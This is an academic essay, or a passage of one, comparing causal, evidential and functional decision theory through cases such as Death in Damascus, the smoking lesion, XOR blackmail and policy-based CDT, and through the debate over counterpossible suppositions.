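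He suggests that CDT may have no answer here, or that it may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. By the measure he proposes, having decided on the coin would be the best of these states, since it is worth 499,999, while having decided on either city is worth 0. The rule would then give CDT the verdict most people want. But each figure is what the agent expects supposing she has made that decision, which is how EDT ranks her acts here. A causal theorist who adopts the rule would need to explain why this ranking counts when no option is stable but not in Newcomb's problem.

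Schwarz tries to weaken the intuition in favour of the coin by supposing that the agent must give up both arms to get it. If she is fairly sure that she will do so, she should think that going straight to Aleppo would give her a fair chance of living with her arms intact. He suggests that people may assume one option must be rational, and choose the coin because going straight to either city clearly isn't. EDT and FDT do recommend paying a very high price, anything below $499,500 on the figures used earlier. But if the alternative is certain death, giving up half the value of her life for an even chance of survival doesn't seem obviously foolish. The high price makes the choice harder, but it doesn't make the $1 coin look like a bad purchase.

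Lu makes a different objection, that nobody could reasonably believe in a Death who foresees how the agent will break a tie between the cities but not how a coin will land. If Death extrapolates from her past behaviour, he has no earlier meetings of this kind to use. If he simulates her reasoning, the simulation will end in the same tie. This second argument shows less than Lu claims, because a choice that seems random to the agent can still have causes in her brain, and Death could foresee it by simulating her whole brain instead of only her reasoning. He still could not predict a coin governed by truly random physics this way, so the description is coherent even if no such predictor exists.

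Lu then compares two penalty kicks in football. The goalkeeper has saved 99% of the kicks he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises her aim with an electric shock but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches her muscles as she kicks. She should use the gadget, and CDT recommends this because the shock prevents him from reading her aim. In the second, he predicts her kick when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks using the gadget is then pointless, and that people want to buy Ahmed's coin because they confuse Death with the goalkeeper who is still watching.

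The comparison does isolate what matters under CDT, which is whether randomising can still affect the prediction. But it is hard to judge the second goalkeeper without doubting his record. If he really saved 99% of kicks with his eyes closed, and only 50% when kickers used the gadget, many people would accept the scar. Lu concedes that refusing Ahmed's coin is highly counterintuitive and that CDT agents fare badly if the case is genuine, but replies that a rational agent can only make the best of the options she has. This is the two-boxer's answer to Newcomb's problem. It is consistent, but accepting it means giving up the intuition about the coin, and it doesn't show that CDT can respect that intuition.

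### Choosing a dominated act

Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they construct a case that doesn't depend on how the theory handles instability. In *Death on Olympus*, the agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death predicts which she will choose and waits there. Escaping him is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, so dying there leaves her with a net $500.

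| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Each city dominates Olympus because it is better in every column, so under CDT she never climbs, whatever she believes about Death's location. She goes to one of the cities, where she dies and gets nothing. Under EDT and FDT, she compares 0 for either city with 500 for Olympus, and climbs. If Death's error rate is e, Olympus is worth 500 − 501e and each city 1,000e, so climbing is still better as long as Death is right more than about two thirds of the time.

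Levinstein and Soares say that every standard version of CDT must reject Olympus. The only possible exception they know of is an unusual theory by Wolfgang Spohn that also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz's extra rule might provide another, since being decided on Olympus is worth 500 and being decided on either city is worth nothing. But the rule would recommend a dominated act, which few causal decision theorists would accept.

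The generality of the case makes it less persuasive against CDT. Without Aleppo, it has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with climbing in place of one-boxing. Staying in Damascus is better than climbing by 1 if Death is in Damascus and by 500 if he is on Olympus, yet people who climb do better. A convinced two-boxer already has a reply to this, so she has little reason to change her mind. Levinstein and Soares say that Newcomb's problem can't decide between the theories because intuitions about it are so divided. They consider the verdicts in their new cases relatively clear, but they don't report asking anyone else. Including Aleppo does make CDT look worse, because an agent who follows it can't even settle on which of the two cities to visit, though both look better to her than climbing.

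### A button and a brain lesion

Levinstein and Soares also discuss two cases from earlier critics and defenders of CDT. In Andy Egan's *Psychopath Button* (2007), an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is quite sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die.

Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 to her if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is, while not pressing is worth 0. Under EDT she doesn't press, because pressing would be strong evidence that she was about to die. Under CDT, being inclined to press makes her more worried that she is a psychopath, which makes her less inclined to press. Her deliberation ends when she is 10% confident that she is one. If all psychopaths press and nobody else does, she is also 10% confident that she will press. Levinstein and Soares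 think CDT comes close to the right answer here, though they object to the small chance of pressing.

Under FDT, they say, she never presses the button. They assume that a psychopath is simply someone who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances, so if her decision function gave a different output, she would be a different kind of person. She can therefore accept that she was born with or without the condition and that pressing the button wouldn't cause it, but still reason, "If I pressed it, I'd be a psychopath."

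They acknowledge that one could model the case differently. If psychopathy is a brain condition that influences her act without going through her reasoning, it works like the lesion in *Murder Lesion*, a case from Joyce's 2012 paper. In that case, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him would improve life in her country by 10, and missing would make it worse by 30. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, while of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit.

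Two thirds of the people who shoot therefore have the lesion. Under EDT, shooting is worth (2/3) × (−30) + (1/3) × 10, or about −16.7, so she doesn't shoot. Under CDT, her initial 20% chance of having the lesion makes shooting worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But as she becomes inclined to shoot, she grows more confident that she has the lesion, until she reaches a balance at a probability of 25%.

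Levinstein and Soares say that she will then shoot with a probability of 25%, however strong the correlation is, but this is true only if the correlation is nearly perfect. With the percentages in the story, a 25% chance of the lesion corresponds to about a 32% chance of shooting. Their main criticism still holds. If nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion, a CDT agent who shoots a quarter of the time gets about −7.5 on average, while someone who never shoots gets 0.

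FDT can't treat the lesion as a cause of its recommendation, because a mathematical function returns the same output whether or not anyone has a lesion. Levinstein and Soares therefore add details to the case. In their version, the lesion affects whether the agent has a built-in impulse to shoot or one to hold back. The impulse determines her action with probability y, and otherwise she follows FDT. When she follows FDT, her chance of having the lesion is still 20%, so shooting is worth 2. Recommending shooting adds 2(1 − y) overall, so FDT recommends it.

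Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to factors that FDT agents can't control. Two-boxers say much the same about the contents of box B. The replies differ only if Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's decision function in a way that the lesion doesn't. The lesion case shows that FDT doesn't simply recommend whatever successful people do. It also shows that FDT's defenders need the predictor's disputed dependence on the decision function to explain why average success counts in favor of one-boxing but not in favor of holding fire.

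### Can deliberation make EDT and CDT agree?

Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires well enough gets no further evidence from her act. EDT would then agree with CDT even in Newcomb's problem. One might expect this "tickle defence" to make the theories agree about Death too. Khan tests the idea with a model by Simon Huttegger. As an agent following EDT deliberates in this model, she becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently has the higher conditional expected utility, and the correlation between her act and the prediction gradually disappears from her beliefs.

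In Newcomb's problem, the order and speed of these changes don't matter. EDT's case for one-boxing depends on how much more probable a full box is if she takes one box than if she takes both. This difference shrinks to zero as the correlation disappears, so she always ends up taking both boxes.

In Death in Damascus the *sum* of two probabilities matters instead. Let a₁ be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and a₂ the probability that he is there given that she flees. Staying is worth a₁L, and fleeing is worth (1 − a₂)L − c, so staying is better when

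a₁ + a₂ > 1 − c/L

With the usual figures, the right-hand side is 0.999. If Death is right 99% of the time about both acts, a₁ is 0.01 and a₂ is 0.99. Khan finds it most plausible that the two probabilities move towards each other at the same rate until they meet at 0.5. Their sum then stays at 1, which is above 0.999, so staying looks better at every stage and the agent becomes certain that she will stay. If the sum had started below 0.999, she would have become certain that she would flee. This kind of deliberation leads the agent to the act EDT recommended at the start, rather than to CDT's balance between staying and fleeing.

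She can reach that balance only if she starts with exactly the right probabilities, or if the two processes run at exactly the right relative speeds along a less direct path. Khan reasonably regards such an agreement as forced. In an example where survival is worth 10 and fleeing costs 1, Khan gives CDT's probability of fleeing as 0.474. With those payoffs and a 99% accurate Death, it should be 0.449, though the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

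The model has an awkward consequence for EDT when the merchant offers his coin. An agent who no longer sees any correlation between her choice and the prediction thinks that staying gives her an even chance of survival, worth 500,000. Buying the coin is worth 499,499, so she declines it, as she would under CDT. Huttegger allows that the correlation may remain if the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can learn by deliberating. In that case she buys the coin, but she may also keep taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

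## Paying for good news, and the role of updating

In the *smoking lesion*, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms, smoking doesn't cause cancer. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and causes a fatal lung cancer in 99% of them, compared with a 1% rate of that cancer among people without the lesion. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion, and nobody predicts what she will do. Smoking is worth 1,000 to her and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000.

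If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the numbers match Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of taking both boxes. Under EDT, refraining is worth 990,000 and smoking 11,000, so she refrains. Under CDT, smoking adds 1,000 however likely she is to have the lesion, so she smokes. She also smokes under FDT because the lesion, unlike a predictor's choice, doesn't depend on what her decision function would return, so a different output wouldn't change her risk of cancer.

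Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and also smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, and they compare two contracts offered to a follower of CDT. She would sign the one described earlier, which binds her before the prediction to take only box B. She would turn down the other, which takes effect before any cancer spreads and binds her not to smoke, because signing it would not improve her chance of survival. So even under CDT, an agent who can commit early enough treats predictors differently from lesions.

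### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells used the tickle defence to argue that EDT also recommends smoking. The "tickle" is the urge to smoke that the lesion produces. Once the agent has noticed this urge, she learns nothing more about her arteries by giving in to it.

Suppose 80% of people who feel the urge have the lesion, and those who give in are no more likely to have it than those who resist. An agent who feels the urge should put her risk of cancer at 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794. This is bad news, but her risk is the same whether or not she smokes. Under EDT, smoking is now worth 207,000 and refraining 206,000, so she smokes.

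EDT recommends refraining only if the agent doesn't know her own desires. In their formal version, Yudkowsky and Soares give her one of two utility functions, one that values smoking and one that doesn't, without telling her which. Eells objected that such ignorance is unrealistic, and they agree. They add that an agent who follows EDT is also misinformed in this case. If everyone around her followed EDT too, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The statistics must therefore come from people who decide differently, and she must not know that she differs from them.

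Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the smoking lesion is "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. Yet their abstract lists it among the problems in which FDT does better than EDT. If they are right about the case, that claim deserves little weight.

They also give a simpler example of EDT's trouble with correlations. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she needs a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost sure that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be strong evidence of a ray and would leave her $900 poorer, so under EDT she takes the $1. If she had been almost sure that she would take the $100, she would have taken that instead. A defender of EDT can reply that she is choosing what to *try* to do, and that trying to take the $100 is not evidence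 of a ray. This reply works if the ray interferes with her hand, but not if it changes her decision.

### A letter about termites

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help EDT. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

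- She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule. The case is usually called *XOR blackmail*, after the logical term "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't blackmail in the normal sense. He has a point, since the predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything.

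Suppose the predictor never errs and the letter has arrived. Given that she pays, she certainly has no termites, and given that she refuses, she certainly has them. Under EDT, she therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays.

To see what this policy costs, let q be the probability of termites before any letter comes:

| Policy | Termites (probability q) | No termites (probability 1 − q) |
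|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter, loses 1,000,000 | Letter, loses 1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses 1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

A refuser expects to lose $1,000,000q, while a payer expects to lose $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q). The extra $1,000(1 − q) buys no protection, because payers have termites exactly as often as refusers. If q is 0.1, payers lose $100,900 on average and refusers lose $100,000.

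Termites and willingness to pay are unrelated in the population as a whole. But both affect who gets the letter, so conditioning on getting it creates a perfect correlation between paying and having a sound house. In the desert, by contrast, conditioning on having been rescued removed the correlation between paying and surviving.

Under CDT, the agent treats the termites as fixed, so paying loses her $1,000. She can foresee that she will refuse, so she infers from the letter that she has termites, and she still refuses. Under FDT, she reasons that a different output would change the cases in which the letter comes but not whether she has termites, so refusing is better by 1,000(1 − q). Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by asking each agent what would have happened if she had paid. The CDT agent answers that she would still have received the letter and had termites, which means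 a perfect predictor would have been wrong. The FDT agent answers that no letter would have come.

An imperfect predictor doesn't change these verdicts. If he misjudges her response 1% of the time and q is 0.1, a payer gets the letter with probability 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892, so she gives away $892 on average. Once she has the letter, her chance of termites is about 0.1% given that she pays and 92% given that she refuses, so under EDT she still pays.

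### A variant about a fatal illness

In this variant, which is not in Soares and Fallenstein or in Yudkowsky and Soares, the agent's life is at stake. A perfect predictor knows whether she has an incurable illness that will kill her within a year. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either she is healthy and will pay, or she is ill and will not pay.

Suppose one person in 1,000 has the illness. Of a million payers, 1,000 die without receiving the predictor's letter, and the other 999,000 receive it, pay and live. Of a million refusers, 1,000 receive the letter and die, and the other 999,000 receive nothing and live. The same number die in each group, but the payers have spent $999 million.

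Yet every payer who receives the letter lives, and every refuser who receives it dies, so an agent following EDT would pay any sum smaller than the value of her life. Being a payer would not have saved a refuser who opens the letter and learns that she is dying, though she may well feel that $1,000 would have. She would still have died, but without receiving a letter. Payers in the desert do survive more often, because the driver's forecast affects whether they live, while in this variant the forecast affects only who receives a letter.

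### How a defender of EDT can reply

David Lewis complained that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, takes the complaint to be that EDT favours acts that bring good news about the world even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but wrong to rest his case on Newcomb's problem. Their reason is that FDT also recommends one-boxing there, and whatever faults FDT has are unrelated to managing the news. The letter about termites avoids this difficulty because FDT and CDT both recommend refusing to pay.

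Self-knowledge and ratifiability do not stop EDT from recommending paying. An agent who knows all her desires still learns from her response to the letter whether she has termites. If she is nearly sure that she will pay, paying still looks better than refusing, so paying is ratifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares note that she refuses only if she gives paying probability zero, because EDT then leaves it out of the options it compares. She would therefore need to know already that refusing is right before EDT could recommend it.

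A bolder reply is to defend paying. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, a thesis on decision theory for artificial agents, Barnett imagines an evidential theorist who argues that the letter and the predictor's infallibility imply that she has termites if she refuses. If a one-boxer may treat a past prediction as varying with her choice, the argument goes, she may treat past termites the same way. Barnett answers that the kind of agent she is affects the prediction but not the termites. FDT makes the same distinction, but an evidential theorist may ask why she should accept it. A follower of CDT can reject the argument more easily, since she treats both the prediction and the termites as fixed.

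The evidential theorist can also reply that the payers' extra loss of 1,000(1 − q) doesn't refute EDT on its own. Weatherson (2024) points out in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two decision theories, there is a case where the first does better on average and another where the second does. But the loss does weaken the argument that EDT must be right about Newcomb's problem because one-boxers end up richer.

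The most promising reply is to keep EDT's conditional probabilities and blame the payment on updating. Before any letter comes, whether the agent would pay is no evidence about termites, so EDT favours a policy of refusing. If q is 0.1, a contract that bound her to refuse would be worth $900 to her. So would an arrangement to have her post destroyed unread, if the predictor knew about it. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent following EDT can expect to suffer from learning more. An evidential theorist who compares policies without updating refuses when the letter comes, so she needs neither the contract nor the arrangement.

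### Which links count, and whether to update

FDT differs from EDT and CDT in two ways. It counts different links between a choice and the world, and it does not update on what the agent has observed. When FDT alone recommends paying the driver, refusing a blackmailer or taking the box with the bomb, either difference could be the reason.

MacDermott and colleagues separate them using *mechanised* causal graphs, in which each variable has an additional node for its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind the agent's act is her decision rule, which serves as a policy. In these graphs, an accurate prediction depends on her rule and not on her act.

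They first classify theories by the links that count:

- An evidential theory conditions on the choice.
- A causal theory intervenes on the choice and follows its physical effects.
- A functional theory intervenes and also follows logical links, so that changing what a program does changes what every copy of it does.

They then divide each kind into theories with updating, which evaluate an act and condition on what the agent has observed, and theories without updating, which evaluate a decision rule and don't condition on observations. With updating, the evidential and causal formulas are the ones given earlier for EDT and CDT, and a functional theory uses CDT's formula on a graph that includes logical links. Without updating, the agent chooses the rule r that maximises E(V | Rule = r) if the theory is evidential, and E(V | do(Rule = r)) if it is causal or functional.

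MacDermott and colleagues apply these six theories to Newcomb's problem, its transparent version and the *twin prisoner's dilemma*. In the dilemma, two agents running the same program must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
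|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| EDT without updating | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT without updating | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Switching off updating changes the verdict about transparent boxes for all three kinds of theory. It changes no verdict about the twins, where the theories disagree only about which links count. In the original Newcomb's problem, it changes only CDT's verdict. The agent there has seen nothing relevant to ignore, so the change must come from evaluating her rule, which affects the forecast, instead of her act, which comes too late to affect it. With transparent boxes, she needs to evaluate rules and also ignore what she sees, since a rule can't affect the contents of a box if she takes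 those contents as given.

The table below shows the verdicts of the same six formulas in the survival cases and the cases in this section. These verdicts hold if predictors are accurate enough and respond to the agent's rule, and if the simulated agent in Bomb sees a bomb.

| Case | With updating | Without updating |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the desert | All refuse to pay | All pay |
| Mechanical blackmail | All pay | All refuse |
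| Bomb | All pay for the safe box | All take the box with the bomb |
| XOR blackmail | EDT pays, the others refuse | All refuse |
| Smoking lesion, desires hidden | EDT refrains, the others smoke | The evidential theory refrains, the others smoke |

In the first three rows, the verdict depends only on whether the agent updates. A person can therefore pay the driver or refuse, whether or not they accept subjunctive dependence. MacDermott and colleagues suspect that EDT without updating is an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only about questionable cases such as the smoking lesion. EDT without updating also doesn't need a graph of logical links, which FDT requires and nobody knows how to construct.

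However, all three theories without updating share a drawback, which is clearest in a case Barnett adapts from Vladimir Nesov. A wealthy psychologist tosses a fair coin. On heads, he gives the agent $1,000,000 if he predicts that she would have paid him $5 on tails. On tails, he asks her for the $5. The coin lands tails. If he predicts perfectly, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 5 = $499,997.50 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so under a theory without updating, she should pay.

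The traveller in the city has at least received something for her money, but this agent pays knowing that she has missed the prize. Barnett accepts the verdict while admitting to having no compelling argument for it in this case, and defends it by pointing out that the same refusal to update works well in the desert. This defence will persuade only people who already think the traveller should pay *because* of what her policy would have earned. Someone who thinks she should pay out of gratitude has no such reason to give the psychologist $5.

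### Paying the driver with policy-based CDT

Barnett's own theory, policy-based CDT, is a causal theory without updating. It is meant to secure FDT's verdict about the driver without asking what would happen if a mathematical function returned something it doesn't return. For each act a, the agent considers having been the kind of agent who does a in this situation:

E(V | do(Policy = "does a in this situation"))

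The policy here is the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's way of deciding. For an artificial agent this would be its original source code, and for a human some collection of neurons.

At the roadside, the traveller already has the neurons that will determine what she does in the city, and they affect her face, which the driver reads. His forecast therefore depends causally on her policy. Paying and refusing then have the same values as under FDT, so she pays.

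This works only if she ignores that she has arrived. If she conditions on being in the city, refusing is better by 1,000, as it is under CDT, even though she is still evaluating policies. Barnett therefore forbids her to condition on anything she has observed between the time her policy took physical form and the time she acts.

The theory does avoid counterpossibles. According to Barnett, FDT asks the agent to suppose a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the worse act would make her rich. By contrast, "if I had had different neurons" is false but possible. In principle, one could also learn the effects of policies by randomly assigning different decision rules to similar agents and seeing how they fare.

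But the verdict now depends on where one locates the policy. Barnett describes a professor who writes a decision algorithm on a whiteboard, which two students then build into two machines. The writing is the policy of both machines, so each should cooperate with the other. If the professor instead asks the students to use their favourite decision theory and they happen to write the same algorithm, each machine has its own policy and should defect, whereas FDT has the machines cooperate in both cases.

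A similar contrast arises in the desert if the driver can't read faces but has studied the traveller's genes and upbringing and worked out from them how she would reason in the city. His forecast doesn't depend causally on her neurons, since he used only the genes and upbringing that shaped them. Policy-based CDT then recommends keeping the money, while FDT recommends paying if he has worked out her reasoning accurately enough.

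It is also unclear what belongs to the policy. In the smoking lesion, Barnett wants to treat the lesion as an outside influence on the policy. If it counted as part of the policy, choosing a policy would mean choosing whether to have the lesion, and the agent would refrain from smoking. Barnett concedes that the choice of where to draw this line looks "worryingly arbitrary".

A similar question arises about earlier acts. In an example Barnett develops from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but she gets $100 off if she registered last year, which she can't remember. If p is her probability of having registered, joining is worth 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50, so she should join only if p is at least one half. But if her policy covered registering as well as joining, the best policy would be to do both, and she would join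 even if she had almost certainly forgotten to register. Barnett replies that an act she is truly unsure about lies outside the policy she now controls. This gives the sensible answer, but the theory can't be applied until we settle what she controls.

A defender of CDT will doubt that the traveller controls her past policy. By the time she reaches the city, she can't change the neurons she had at the roadside, just as she can't change the driver's forecast. Barnett argues that anyone free to choose an act is also free to choose a policy that includes it, since a policy is just a collection of such choices. This is plausible for her current policy, but the driver responded to the policy she had at the roadside.

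## Does a prediction depend on the choice it predicts?

Barnett's traveller can justify paying the driver by the ordinary causal effects of the policy she already had at the roadside. FDT relies on a stronger claim, that the driver's forecast depends on the output of the traveller's decision function, wherever and whenever anyone computes it. If so, when she imagines choosing differently, she should also imagine a different forecast. CDT's defenders think she should hold the forecast fixed, because the driver has already made it.

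### The calculator argument

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Two working calculators display the same answer to the same sum because both depend on what the sum is.
2. A good predictor and the agent are like these calculators. He works out what her decision function returns, and later she does too.
3. Someone who imagines that 6288 + 1048 had a different answer should imagine both displays changing.
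4. So if the agent imagines her decision function returning a different act, she should imagine the prediction changing as well. Holding it fixed is a mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the calculators' agreement doesn't depend on an ordinary cause such as their builders' shared mathematical tradition, since humans and aliens who discovered arithmetic independently would also build calculators that agree. A reader of Schwarz's post points to a similar idea in John Leslie's *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw* (1991). In Leslie's example, someone with a perfect clone who kills a bird with a stone ensures that the clone kills one too, although her stone never touches the second bird. Leslie called this relation quasi-causation.

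A predictor's mistakes weaken the link between the prediction and the choice but don't remove it. Similarly, if two calculators are working on the same problem and there is a small chance that a cosmic ray has disturbed one of them, its display is still excellent evidence of what the other will show.

Defenders of CDT reply that the prediction is past, so nothing the agent does now can alter it. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this. They disagree about what she should imagine changing when she compares acts, and the calculator analogy does not settle this disagreement because a display could differ for two reasons. The sum could have been different, in which case every working calculator would show the new answer, or one machine could have malfunctioned, in which case the other would still show 7336. Under FDT the agent imagines a different choice as a change in the sum, while under CDT she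 imagines it as a change in one display. The analogy makes FDT's approach intelligible, but someone who thinks that she is only deciding what one body does at one moment will prefer CDT's.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT leads to absurdity because an agent who follows it has to imagine a perfect predictor making a mistake when considering a different choice, as in the case of the letter about termites. They also object that the agent has to imagine acting differently while its decision function stays the same, which they say is impossible.

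Schwarz denies that CDT involves anything impossible. He imagines the agent taking one box by imagining that her decision function returns "one box". If the predictor sometimes errs, this is an ordinary situation in which the predictor has erred. The objection therefore applies only when the predictor cannot be wrong, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's comparisons also involve impossibilities.

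*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, offers a better test of the causal reply. In its version of the problem, the agent first commits herself to one box or two. The predictor then runs his program, without looking at what she chose, and fills box B accordingly. The prediction now comes after her choice, yet under CDT she still takes both boxes, because her act has no influence on the program. The case for two-boxing therefore cannot rest only on the past being fixed. A defender of CDT can say that only influence ever mattered, but must then give up the picture of money already sitting in the box, which is probably what convinces most two-boxers.

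The post's conclusion that a follower of CDT cannot believe in reliable predictors of herself is too strong. The case of Death showed that she can believe in such a predictor and still set that belief aside when she compares her options.

Critics also object that FDT's followers are deluded, because they act as though they controlled the past and the truths of mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that CDT has the same difficulty with control. In a deterministic world a follower of CDT can perform only one act, yet she compares several, just as a follower of FDT compares several outputs of a function that can return only one. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to imagining alternatives at all. But CDT's defenders object to imagining a different past along with a different choice, and determinism gives them no reason to do so.

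### Two ways to understand "if I were to refuse"

Perhaps we can decide what to hold fixed by looking at ordinary English. Suppose a woman missed the eight o'clock train. When we say "If she had caught it, she would have been at work by nine", we keep the past as it was and work out what would have followed. When we say "If she had caught it, she would have got up earlier", we infer what must have come before the supposed change. Philosophers call the second sentence a *backtracking* conditional.

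Suppose an agent can see that box B is empty. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says it is natural to think that if she took only that box, she would get nothing. He grants, citing Terry Horgan, that a backtracking reading of that conditional may become available if the predictor is highly reliable. On that reading, she would get a million, because the predictor would have foreseen her choice and filled the box. But the usual reading remains available, and it is much more natural when the predictor is less reliable.

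The same sentence can therefore be true on one reading and false on the other. A traveller in the city can say "If I were to refuse, I would be $1,000 richer" or "If I were to refuse, he would have left me in the desert". Both are acceptable English, and English usage doesn't settle which should guide her. Schwarz points out that the long-run success of one-boxers is no evidence about what an English sentence means. By the same reasoning, what the sentence usually means is weak evidence about whether to pay.

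FDT could not simply adopt the backtracking reading, because that would also permit inferences the theory is meant to exclude. "If I were to refrain from smoking, I would not have had the lesion" is a backtracking conditional, and so is "If I were to refuse to pay, I would have had termites". An agent following FDT is supposed to reason back from the choice to a prediction, but never to a lesion or to termites. FDT's defenders need to explain the difference, and they can't do so from the grammar of "if".

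If Yudkowsky and Soares were right about what would happen if an agent acted differently, FDT would arguably be a form of CDT. Schwarz notes that Gibbard and Harper, among others, define the value of an act by what would be the case if the agent performed it. A correspondent quoted in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a post from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, also doubts that FDT is a rival theory. He sees it as a way to write down problems that contain very good predictors, which people can then solve by standard methods. This is an attractive compromise, but the two sides would still disagree about how to write down the problems. FDT's defenders will draw an arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction, and CDT's defenders will ask why a choice made today should count as changing that function.

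*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* quotes Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the disagreement is about what decision theory is meant to do and what words like "right" mean. That may explain why the two camps so often talk past each other. It does not answer the objections that follow, because even someone who only wants to build a successful agent needs to know which action FDT's formula selects.

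### Supposing something mathematically false

In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that FDT gives no verdicts, because nobody can say what would follow if a mathematical function returned a different output than it does. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, written in reply, defends FDT's verdicts but leaves this argument to people who know the research on such suppositions.

The argument is older than that exchange, and Schwarz gives the most careful version. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood in order to refute it, such as that there is a largest prime number, they accept everything that follows from it. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, they have the problem Barnett described, because anything follows from a contradiction. It would then be true that if the traveller's function had returned "refuse", the driver would have left her behind, and also that he would have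 rescued her.

One can try to avoid this by looking for the *closest* world in which the falsehood holds. MacAskill tried to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Since the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he ended up with a world without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value. An agent can't compare paying with refusing if one of them has to be evaluated in such a world.

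Schwarz also worries that an agent who supposes that her function returned "refuse" will have incoherent beliefs. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. If these axioms imply that the function returned "pay", she is certain of the axioms but not of what they entail, so her degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem of Joyce's about which preferences lead to maximising expected utility, but the theorem assumes that degrees of belief do obey these laws. Schwarz also asks how much else changes when the agent supposes a different output. FDT might in fact return one act for problem P and another for problem P′. If supposing a different output for P also changes the output for P′, she might pay one person because of what paying would have gained her in a quite different problem.

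Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation probably contains a contradiction. They add that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a particular prediction would differ, and that people already answer these fairly well. The comparison with mathematicians works only for someone who doesn't know the answer yet. Before calculating a distant digit of π, a person can sensibly give each possible digit a probability of one tenth. An agent who is still deliberating is in much the same position about what her own decision function will return. Once she has worked that out, supposing a different output is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 when she knows it is 7336.

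Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, cites logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one already knows. He thinks this substantially answers the worry about incoherent probabilities. But he concedes that researchers have so far used it to define only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT, namely how probable the prediction is *given* that the function returns "refuse". He calls the problem of finding the right supposition so grave that it would seem damning if another theory could avoid it.

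Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar reply and objects that it turns FDT into a version of EDT that doesn't update. He is right that the theory would then give a different verdict on smoking than Yudkowsky and Soares do. But the two theories give the same verdicts on the driver, the blackmailer and the bomb, so a defender who cares mainly about those cases could accept the change and lose little.

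Schwarz suggests that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who refuses, rather than suppose a mathematical falsehood. This supposition is also false, but it is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which she imagines using a different decision function. They object that the predictor has studied the function she actually uses, so she must still imagine different predictions of that function.

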